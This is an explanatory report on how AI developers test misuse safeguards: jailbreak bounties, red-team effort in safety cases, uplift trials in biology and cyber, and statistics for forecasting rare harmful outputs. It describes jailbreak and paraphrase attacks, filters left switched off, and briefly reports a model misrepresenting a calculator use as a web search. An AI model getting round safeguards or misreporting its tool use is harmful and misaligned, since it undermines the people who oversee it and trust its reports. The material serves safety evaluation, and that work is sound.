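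A prize that OpenAI announced on launch day could have helped to show what flaws remained. According to OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), approved researchers could attack the released agent from 29 July, and the first to get answers to all ten biology and chemistry questions with one jailbreak would receive $25,000. This was close to the right experiment because it had new testers, the finished product and a clear definition of success. However, every participant had to sign a non-disclosure agreement covering all findings, so the public would learn the outcome only if OpenAI released it. Even if nobody won the prize, readers could conclude little from that without knowing how many people tried and how many hours they spent.

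### Testing biological safeguards in 2026

OpenAI still used the High and Critical levels in November 2026, though it had been revising the framework since the summer (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate biology evaluations for each level. Some test much more than the ability to answer questions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one that measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can complete alone, using harmless organisms.

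Outside testers also had a better chance to check repairs before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several variants of the same model: one without biological safeguards, one with only the filters switched off, and others with full protection. An early variant with the filters off rarely refused a set of dangerous requests, unlike the earlier GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio told OpenAI, received an updated variant that refused every request in the set, and delivered its final report four days before the public release. The fully protected variants had refused throughout, so testing only those would not have revealed that one layer of the defence had almost stopped working.

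SecureBio's account clearly improves on the agent's system card because the testers themselves published the failure, the repair and the retest. But they retested with the same requests, which can confirm a repair without showing how hard the next flaw would be to find. The episode also shows that safeguards can get worse from one model to the next. OpenAI saw this more widely. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's statement that it adjusted the models' refusals after "observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". Assessors therefore cannot assume that an older model's test results hold for its successor.

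In 2025 OpenAI also planned a less restricted version of the agent for vetted life-science users. GPT-Rosalind-6, released in October 2026, applies that idea to a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. It has looser limits, and only organisations that OpenAI approves can use it. It refused 9.4% of questions on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, while the standard version refused 29.2%, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). Jailbreak tests cover a smaller part of the risk for such a product, so an assessor also has to examine how OpenAI vets its customers and how well those customers control their own accounts.

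Anthropic has focused more on jailbreaks in circulation. By May 2025, it was paying outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of them, which may uncover methods that nobody would submit for a prize. In a 2026 risk report, Anthropic assesses the threat from highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks and presents evidence on how available they are and how the company remedies them. This evidence is closer to the information missing from OpenAI's 2025 card than another count of repaired flaws would be.

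Anthropic also disclosed a gap in its filters' coverage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's blocking classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. No jailbreak test would have caught this, because red-teamers who attack a product with its filters on cannot discover that the filters are off somewhere else. OpenAI stated in 2025 that its filters covered all of the agent's traffic, and an auditor would have to check that claim in the company's logs.

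## A worked safety case: from attacker effort to expected harm

OpenAI argued that ChatGPT agent was safe enough to launch because jailbreaks would be hard to find and quick to fix, but it published few figures to support either claim. A *safety case* sets out such an argument in full so that others can check each step. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) follows the UK Ministry of Defence in defining it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and the car industry and healthcare have since done the same.

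A developer starts with one overall claim and divides it into smaller claims until it has evidence for each. The simplest argument is that the model is too weak to cause a given harm. Google DeepMind calls this an *inability* safety case in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Once a model can cause that harm, the developer has to base the argument on safeguards instead.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for an imaginary developer's AI assistant. The assistant could meaningfully help a *novice*, someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, to cause large-scale harm. The developer wants to show that, with the safeguards on, the assistant adds no more than a threshold *T* to expected annual harm.

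### Measuring attackers' effort

Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that covers what a novice would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get answers to them, in any order and any wording. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as an answer from the same model without safeguards. This produces a curve for each red-teamer of requests fulfilled against time spent.

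Account bans would keep interrupting the test, so Clymer and colleagues switch them off in the main evaluation. When testers do something that would have got them banned, the developer tells them and adds a penalty to their time. A second team sets the penalty by trying to get around the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust it for illegal methods that testers cannot try.

The testers also need a reason to try hard. In the example, they earn a bonus for success, own no shares in the developer, and lose their place if they do much worse than their colleagues. They are allowed to search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could.

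### The uplift model

The developer then feeds the curves into an *uplift model*, which estimates how much harm the assistant adds. These are its inputs, with slightly simplified symbols:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Attempts per year | Threat experts |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Threat experts |
| *f(t)* | How many people are willing to spend time *t* on an attempt | Threat experts |
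| *p₀(t)* | Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Threat experts |
| *pᵤ(t)* | The same chance with an unrestricted assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| *Q* | Requests a novice makes per day to an unrestricted assistant | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| *E(r)* | Time needed to get *r* requests past the safeguards | Red team |

Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the damage, times the average chance of success across people who give up early and late:

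*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

The developer calculates *R* once with *p₀*, for a world without the assistant, and once with *pₛ*, the chance of success with the safeguarded assistant. The difference is the uplift. (The formula as printed in the paper has *pᵤ* where *p₀* belongs, apparently by mistake.) The red team's results determine *pₛ*:

*pₛ(r/Q + E(r)) = pᵤ(r/Q)*

Safeguards delay an attacker by the time it takes to evade them. Suppose a novice makes five requests a day and needs 100 answers. Without safeguards, that takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards for 100 requests takes another 40 days, the novice doesn't reach the same chance of success until day 60, and many people will have given up by then.

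Taken literally, this formula fails when safeguards are very strong. It could give people a lower chance of success with the assistant than without it, although in reality they would stop using it. A developer should therefore use the higher of *pₛ* and *p₀* at each point in time. Otherwise, the developer may count attacks that would have happened anyway as prevented by the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues make six assumptions: that nobody succeeds with less than two weeks' work; that a fixed number of attempts start at an even pace through the year; that attempts are independent; that the assistant affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes; that novices ask the same questions in the same order as they would without safeguards; and that novices gain nothing from asking more than a fixed number a day. They concede that some of these are false, but say that a developer can make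 them all conservative, so that errors overstate the risk. The fourth assumption is the hardest to defend, because a capable assistant might also lead more people to try or help them do more damage. A developer could compensate by raising *a* and *D*, but would have to guess by how much.

### The threshold and the months after launch

The comparison with *T* requires a number, but developers' published frameworks mostly describe their thresholds in words. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use expected harm to derive common numerical thresholds for the industry. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but found the evidence on biological weapons too limited to support any number. This gap is serious because a safety case of this kind should work best for slow projects such as building a biological weapon.

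The imaginary developer launches only if the estimated harm is below *T*. Its red team keeps working after the launch, and if the forecast approaches *T*, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues simulated the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak appears and the safeguards stop working altogether. With their example figures, risk took three months to exceed *T*, so a response within one month would be fast enough. It would be too slow for an attack that takes only days, which they leave to future work. The month also begins only when the developer notices the problem.

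The finished case has eleven claims at its lowest level, including that the test requests are representative, that the assistant behaves the same way in tests as in use, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that high confidence in the overall claim requires extremely high confidence in every part. If each of the eleven claims independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them were true would be only 57%. The overall claim may be more likely than that, since a cautious estimate in one place can make up for an error in another, but the developer has to show that it does.

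### An invented example

Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain harm. Without the model 1% of them succeed, and with its full help 3% would. The red team's results suggest that 20% will get past the safeguards, and the rest carry on without the model. The expected number of successes per year is then:

*100 × (0.20 × 3% + 0.80 × 1%) = 1.4*

Without the model there would be one success a year, so the model adds 0.4 a year. If the red team misjudged the attackers and 60% get past, there would be 2.2 successes a year, and the model would add 1.2 of them.

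With a threshold of 0.5 added successes a year, the developer would launch the model on the first estimate and hold it back on the second. The decision changes at 25%, so an estimate of 20% leaves little room for error.

The number of added successes equals the number of attempts, times the share who get past, times the rise in the chance of success. Doubling the attempts or the share doubles the result to 0.8. Doubling the success rate with full help to 6% raises the result to 1.0. The formula is about equally sensitive to all three inputs, so the largest error in the result would come from the input that the developer could misestimate by the largest factor. Here that is the share who get past, which was wrong by a factor of three.

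Using averages can cause an error just as large. Suppose the 20 people who get past the safeguards are also the most able, and the model raises their chance of success from 4% to 10%. For the other 80, full help would have raised it from 0.25% to 1.25%. The averages across all 100 are still 1% and 3%, and the safeguards still stop as many people as the red team predicted, but the model adds 1.2 expected successes instead of the 0.4 calculated from the averages.

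Red teams can misjudge attackers because testers are few and stay within the law, while a popular assistant has millions of users. Clymer and colleagues reply that the testers are skilled and well paid, and that the rules make their task easier because they can start with the easiest requests and resubmit an answer until it scores well. This supports the claim that the average tester is more capable than the average novice. But novices can reuse other people's jailbreaks, so the developer should compare its testers with the best jailbreaker among all its users. Searching for circulating jailbreaks after launch may therefore matter more than testing before it.

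### Evidence from a laboratory

The rise from 1% to 3% is also an estimate, and developers seldom have good data for it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) reports that red-team reports rarely measure what people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. Test scores are a poor substitute for this measurement. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, notes that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into laboratory work.

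Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In summer 2025, they gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The trial tested what the models can add when they run without safety classifiers.

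Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five (6.6%) without them. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), which is compatible with the models hindering people or more than doubling their success rate. Forecasters had expected 27% with the models and 12% without them. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

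There were signs of a small benefit. People with the models succeeded more often at growing cells (69% against 55%), a difference just short of statistical significance, and got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. In the invented example, with a 1.4-fold rise the model would add about 0.08 successes a year instead of 0.4, and even at the top of the range it would add 0.32.

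Another 2026 study would change the developer's decision. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without them on biology tasks done at a computer. With that ratio, the model in the example would add 0.63 successes, which is above the threshold of 0.5 and more than seven times as many as with the laboratory estimate. Neither ratio directly measures success in an attack, but the laboratory trial is the better guide to a harm that requires physical work, and the computer study is more relevant to planning and design.

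A developer releasing a model in late 2026 cannot use the trial to show that its model adds little. Hong and colleagues warn against treating it as a worst-case estimate. Some failures came from the models, which frequently gave participants wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and a newer model may make fewer such mistakes. Others came from the difficulty of learning manual skills from text, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better models may help less with manual skills, but only another trial can show whether that is true. Many participants also made limited use of the tools, and 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture for advice.

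The trial also does not support a figure for trained biologists, whose main obstacles may be different. Its success rates of 5% to 7% are not estimates for real attackers, because the researchers supplied an equipped laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. The trial does support the narrower conclusion that, in mid-2025, strong test scores greatly overstated what novices could do in a laboratory.

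Even a large gain in laboratory skill would not increase harm by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

### Putting numbers on cyber misuse

Cybercrime happens constantly, so there is more data for estimating its harm. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation SaferAI, models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable institutions. For each, it estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do, first without AI and then with it.

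No data connect a model's test scores to these four quantities, so the researchers asked experts. They approached 43, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave about 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discussed them with the others and revised them. These estimates covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible figures.

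With the best AI of late 2025, the modelled harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios. The number of attackers and the damage per attack both contributed to the increase, which is a reason to doubt Clymer and colleagues' assumption that an assistant only saves attackers time.

The ranges were very wide. In the ransomware scenario, where both human and simulated experts gave estimates, the human experts' figures for the increase in total harm were sometimes ten or more times higher. The two groups agreed closely on probabilities but not on quantities such as the number of attackers, where the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. One human expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. The modelled falls in harm in the other two scenarios may also be partly artificial, because the simulated experts gave narrower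 ranges than those used for the baseline.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so a developer would still have to account for the effect of its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues found that the evidence is weakest for that effect. Their estimate of the worldwide harm from cybercrime without AI is better supported, but its 90% interval still runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, around an estimate of $500 billion. A model that increased this harm by 1% would add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year.

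Defenders of such estimates argue that a decision to launch relies on a guess about these quantities whether or not anyone writes it down. Written estimates at least show where experts disagree, such as on the number of attackers or the damage. SaferAI's earlier *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) also notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert estimates for power plants. The comparison is limited because reactors change much more slowly than AI models and have long operating records.

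When experts' estimates vary widely, a developer can repeat the calculation with each expert's figures. Averaging them would hide any credible estimate that puts the added harm above the threshold. If the added harm stays below the threshold every time, the disagreement does not affect the decision. If it crosses the threshold under some credible estimates, the developer should strengthen the safeguards or collect better evidence before launch.

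### What safety engineers would demand

In the example by Clymer and colleagues, the developer sets the threshold, hires the testers and chooses the experts. "Expert assessment" is the only evidence listed for several claims, including that the test requests are representative and that the inputs to the uplift model are conservative. A developer eager to launch could get a favourable result without making any false statements by consulting experts who tend to give low estimates, and outsiders might not notice. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a review in which no model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests.

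A safety case makes these choices easier to challenge. Clymer and colleagues put an interactive version of their uplift model online, where a critic who expects more attackers can enter a higher number and see whether the conclusion still holds. Such checks require the developer to disclose its inputs. Some inputs could help attackers, so an independent reviewer may have to examine those in confidence.

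Feakins and colleagues have a more basic objection, which is that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case but left out much of what makes it useful in dangerous industries. Engineers in those industries start the case when they begin developing a system and maintain it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because tests found nothing wrong. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, rather than because test planes didn't crash.

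They propose that developers list hazards in a log, try to eliminate each one, and use safeguards to reduce any that remain. A *risk owner* then decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. Without this process, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision without scrutiny. They also ask who chooses the hazards. A case limited to hazards that could cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage leaves out the psychological harm that sycophancy can cause, so it would not have covered the GPT-4o update.

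Part of this criticism does not apply to the example by Clymer and colleagues, who continue testing after release and describe a safety case as an ongoing process. However, they do start late, taking the dangerous capability as given and discussing the removal of harmful training data only in an appendix, where they note that this removal may not work. Feakins and colleagues accept that AI has no established industry standards from which to derive safety requirements, and that many quantitative methods may not transfer to such unpredictable systems. They would keep developers' existing capability tests and system cards and use them as material for hazard logs.

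British safety regulation also requires more than a result below a threshold. Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", the risk owner must keep reducing a risk until the burden of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In the invented example, if the only requirement were to stay below 0.5 added successes, the developer could stop at an estimate of 0.4. But if a second filter would halve the share of people who get past the safeguards, reducing the estimate to 0.2, the principle would require the developer to install it unless the expense and the wrongly refused questions were grossly disproportionate to that reduction.

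## Estimating failures too rare to appear in tests

A safety case and the formula for expected harm both depend on how often a model fails. Testers usually have no rate for the rarest failures because they have never seen one happen. A model that fails once in a million queries has a 99.7% chance of passing a test of 3,000 queries. In a product that answers a million queries a day, the same model would fail about once a day.

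### Expected failures and the chance of at least one

"About once a day" is an average. The expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of queries, which here is one a day. The chance of at least one failure on a given day is lower:

*1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%*

On the other 37% of days nothing goes wrong, and days with two or more failures bring the average back up to one. For a product with a million queries a day, the two figures compare as follows at different failure rates:

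| Failure rate | Expected failures per day | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01 | 1% | 97% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.001 | 0.1% | 31% |

An assessor needs the expected number of failures for harms that add up, such as insults to customers. For a failure that must never happen, the chance of at least one occurrence over the product's lifetime matters more.

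The percentages assume that failures are independent. If failures come in bursts of 100, perhaps because a jailbreak spreads on a forum, they can still average one a day even though only about 1% of days have any. The product could then run for three months without an incident before the first burst.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose testers put 3,000 queries to a model and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of a clean run of *n* tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

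*(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n*

Under the statistical rule of three, if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. For 3,000 clean tests the limit is 0.1%, which at a million queries a day is compatible with up to 1,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests, and that result would still be compatible with up to one failure a day.

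The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were 0.1% or more, at most one such test in twenty would find no failures. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe before the test. The 0.1% limit also assumes that the testers notice every failure. If their judge misses half of them, the limit doubles to 0.2%.

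The rule works only if testers draw their queries at random from the model's expected use. Red-teamers instead choose prompts that seem likely to break the model, so the failure rate on their prompts is usually far higher than in ordinary use. But a red-team exercise that finds no failures doesn't give an upper limit for ordinary use, because customers ask things that no tester thought of. Testing the same query 3,000 times gives an upper limit only for that query's failure rate.

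Recent conversations are a better source. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains how the company tested the replay method it used for GPT-5.4, in which a new model rewrites the last answer in past conversations. In the full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast the rates of up to 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5 models, then measured the actual rates after release. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured rate.

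Williams and colleagues also compared replay with a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 comparable cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, while the prompt set did so in only seven, which is close to chance. For GPT-5.4, however, assuming no change from the previous model was about as accurate overall as replay. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

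Williams and colleagues left out traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise and from companies that build on OpenAI's models, so a deployer such as a bank would have to replay its own customers' conversations instead of adopting these rates. Outside researchers without access to logs can use public conversations. Estimates from a public collection from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from OpenAI's recent traffic.

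OpenAI says replay cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Estimating rates this low requires information beyond a simple count of failures.

### Forecasting from the worst queries in a small test

An ordinary test records only whether an answer was harmful. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing a harmful answer. Two queries may both look safe when each is tried once, even if one has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. The pattern among the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test can help predict the highest one among many more queries.

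The forecast takes four steps:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability *p* into a score, *ψ = −log(−log p)*, which rises as *p* rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and note, for each, the share *S* of all test queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line through these ten points: *log S = aψ + b*.
4. For a deployment with *n* queries, find the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, *Q = −(log n + b)/a*, and convert it back into a probability, *p = exp(−exp(−Q))*.

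(The paper's last step has the opposite sign in front of *b*, apparently by mistake.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the risk of floods and storms. The largest values of many random quantities follow one of three standard patterns, and for one, the Gumbel distribution, the points fall on a line. Jones and colleagues give reasons to expect this pattern in language models but do not prove it.

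Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in a hundred has at least a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst query has a 1 in 10^4 chance. Going from 100 queries to 1,000 has then reduced the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase reduces it by another third, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 10,000 queries would therefore produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Testers who asked each of the original 1,000 queries once would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

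To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues chose ten questions about dangerous chemicals and nine about biological agents. They used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that does not refuse requests to write 100,000 queries for each question, and removed those that already contained the answer. They then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models of both. To save computation, they measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence per question, which they could calculate directly from the model's probabilities for each word.

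The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting from 900 queries to 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the top ten. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may encourage a developer to launch.

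In a smaller experiment closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a telling keyword. They correctly forecast 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed in more than half its tries. They also applied the method to harm without an attacker, by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different standing instructions and asking it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by five percentage points on average.

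Most of the risk can come from many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, none looks dangerous, but the chance that at least one does is 63%. Jones and colleagues found this kind of accumulated risk in their data and also forecast it from 1,000 test queries, with an average error of a factor of about 20.

They never tested a forecast across more than three orders of magnitude, because checking a forecast would require generating the larger set of queries. They suggest that reaching billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation. That is optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion means extending a line fitted to ten points across six orders of magnitude.

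### Counting failures in a less safe copy

Jones and colleagues relied on a fixed sentence because measuring the chance of *any* harmful answer can take thousands of samples per query. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by sampling on that scale. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and had a judge program classify 10,000 answers to each request. For comparison, they also generated one answer by always choosing the model's most likely next word.

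| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one try | Queries with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B is the share of queries on which it failed at least once, not its failure rate per attempt. It still shows that the model's refusals were less reliable than a single attempt suggested. By the rule of three, even 10,000 answers to one query without a failure only put an upper bound of about 0.03% on the failure rate for that query.

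Importance sampling gives similar information for less work. Instead of waiting for the model to fail, Angell and colleagues draw answers from a copy of it that they have altered to refuse less often. They then correct for the alteration by giving each answer a weight. The weight is the probability that the original model would have written exactly that answer, divided by the probability that the altered copy would:

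*estimated failure rate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)*

Here *k* is the number of answers, *xᵢ* is one of them, *p* is its probability under the original model and *q* is its probability under the copy. The value of *h* is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not.

Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, and every harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely from the copy, so the copy gives one once in ten tries. In 500 answers from the copy, about 50 will be harmful. Each has a weight of 0.001, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original's true rate. If the 500 answers came from the original instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

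In practice the weights vary, and the method can go wrong if the original sometimes gives a kind of harmful answer that the copy almost never gives. Most runs will then miss those answers and produce an estimate that is too low. Occasionally a run will include one with an enormous weight and produce an estimate that is far too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but a developer normally has only one run.

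Angell and colleagues got estimates similar to those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For their 313 queries, this means roughly 160,000 to 310,000 answers instead of 3.1 million. The method also worked for sycophancy and hallucination, which they tested on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with 20 leading questions for each. With the same number of answers, it was at least as accurate as plain sampling, and it helped most where the failure was rarest. A developer could use it to estimate how often a suspected problem occurs, such as the one OpenAI's testers suspected in GPT-4o.

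The estimates are hardest to check for the rarest failures, where they would be most useful. If one of 10,000 plain samples is harmful, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so matching that count is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. For one query to Phi-4, Angell and colleagues report a probability of five in a trillion, which no feasible number of plain samples could confirm.

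Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, therefore used events whose true probability they could establish independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For the events that were easiest to verify, at rates below one in ten million, their version of importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. With 128 answers per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. They also point out that Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build the altered copy, which may be hard to find if the failure is very rare. Their method doesn't need such examples, but they tested it only on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

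### Small changes in wording

A model's failure rate on one query may be a poor guide to its failure rate on the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without designing them to trick the target model. Some paraphrases changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. When asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer. For the most dangerous of the 25 paraphrases, the chance was 19%.

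The researchers confirmed the effect with plain sampling on 100 of the requests. In 100 tries at each request's original wording, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests. With the worst paraphrase of each, it did so for 61%. A red-team finding that records only one prompt can therefore greatly understate or overstate the risk of the underlying request. Testers should try several wordings before reporting a rate.

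With estimates for enough queries, a developer can also make a forecast for queries it has not tested. If *F* is the share of tested queries whose failure rate is no higher than some level, then among *n* new queries drawn from the same source:

*chance that at least one exceeds the level = 1 − F^n*

For example, if 1% of tested queries fail more than one time in ten, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new queries will do so. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and found that it predicted the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test, because a random split of paraphrases puts different wordings of the same request in both groups. The formula also gives a chance of zero for any level that no tested query exceeded, whereas the line that Jones and colleagues fit can extend beyond the data. The two methods work well together because importance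 sampling can estimate the probabilities of real harmful answers, and the line can extrapolate from them.

### How far to trust the estimates

Errors by the judge matter more as failures become rarer. Suppose a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. After 10,000 tries per query, 63% of the queries would appear to have failed at least once, almost the same as the result for Qwen2.5-7B. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, and a few such mistakes could account for part of the increases in their table. People should therefore read the flagged answers, at least for queries where the judge found only one or two.

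Importance sampling also requires access to the model's internals, to alter the copy and calculate the probabilities. Developers have this access to their own models, but deployers and auditors usually do not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's answers. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If 10% of prompts produce an answer longer than some length, 10% of those produce a much longer one, and 10% of those an extremely long one, then one prompt in 1,000 produces an extremely long answer. The method generates variations of the prompts that pass each stage, which avoids sampling thousands of ordinary prompts.

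Eshra and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ten open models, using as few as 200 queries per estimate. But they measured only excessive length on the two commercial models, and length and repetition on the others. The method needs a behaviour that comes in degrees, so that testers can tell when they are getting closer to it, and they cannot tell this for many dangerous answers. The prompts were also artificial strings of words, and the researchers say their figures do not estimate how common the behaviour is in deployment.

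All these forecasts assume that future use will resemble the test. For ordinary users, this may be reasonable over a short period. Williams and colleagues found that differences between the replay and the real product caused more of their largest errors than changes in what people asked did. Without those differences, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. But they compared the two only for GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT, and a new tool or a much more capable model could change people's requests more abruptly. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast after launch with live queries, which would show whether the worst cases are getting closer to failure.

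Attackers are a bigger problem, because they change their requests in response to the model's answers. An attacker would need about 6,900 tries for an even chance of success with a query that works once in 10,000 tries, and might lose the account long before then. A paraphrase that works 19% of the time would take only four tries. A sensible attacker will reword the request instead of repeating it, so a low average success rate across queries doesn't mean that attackers will rarely succeed. For misuse, a developer still needs to measure how much effort skilled people need to find a wording that works, as in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues.

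Even a perfect estimate of how often a failure occurs does not measure the harm it causes. In one example from Angell and colleagues, the judge classified as harmful an answer that gave general information about fake identity documents and warned that they are illegal. Jones and colleagues included a question about which strain of anthrax the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had used. The strain is a matter of historical record, so a model that reveals it once in a million queries has probably done no damage.

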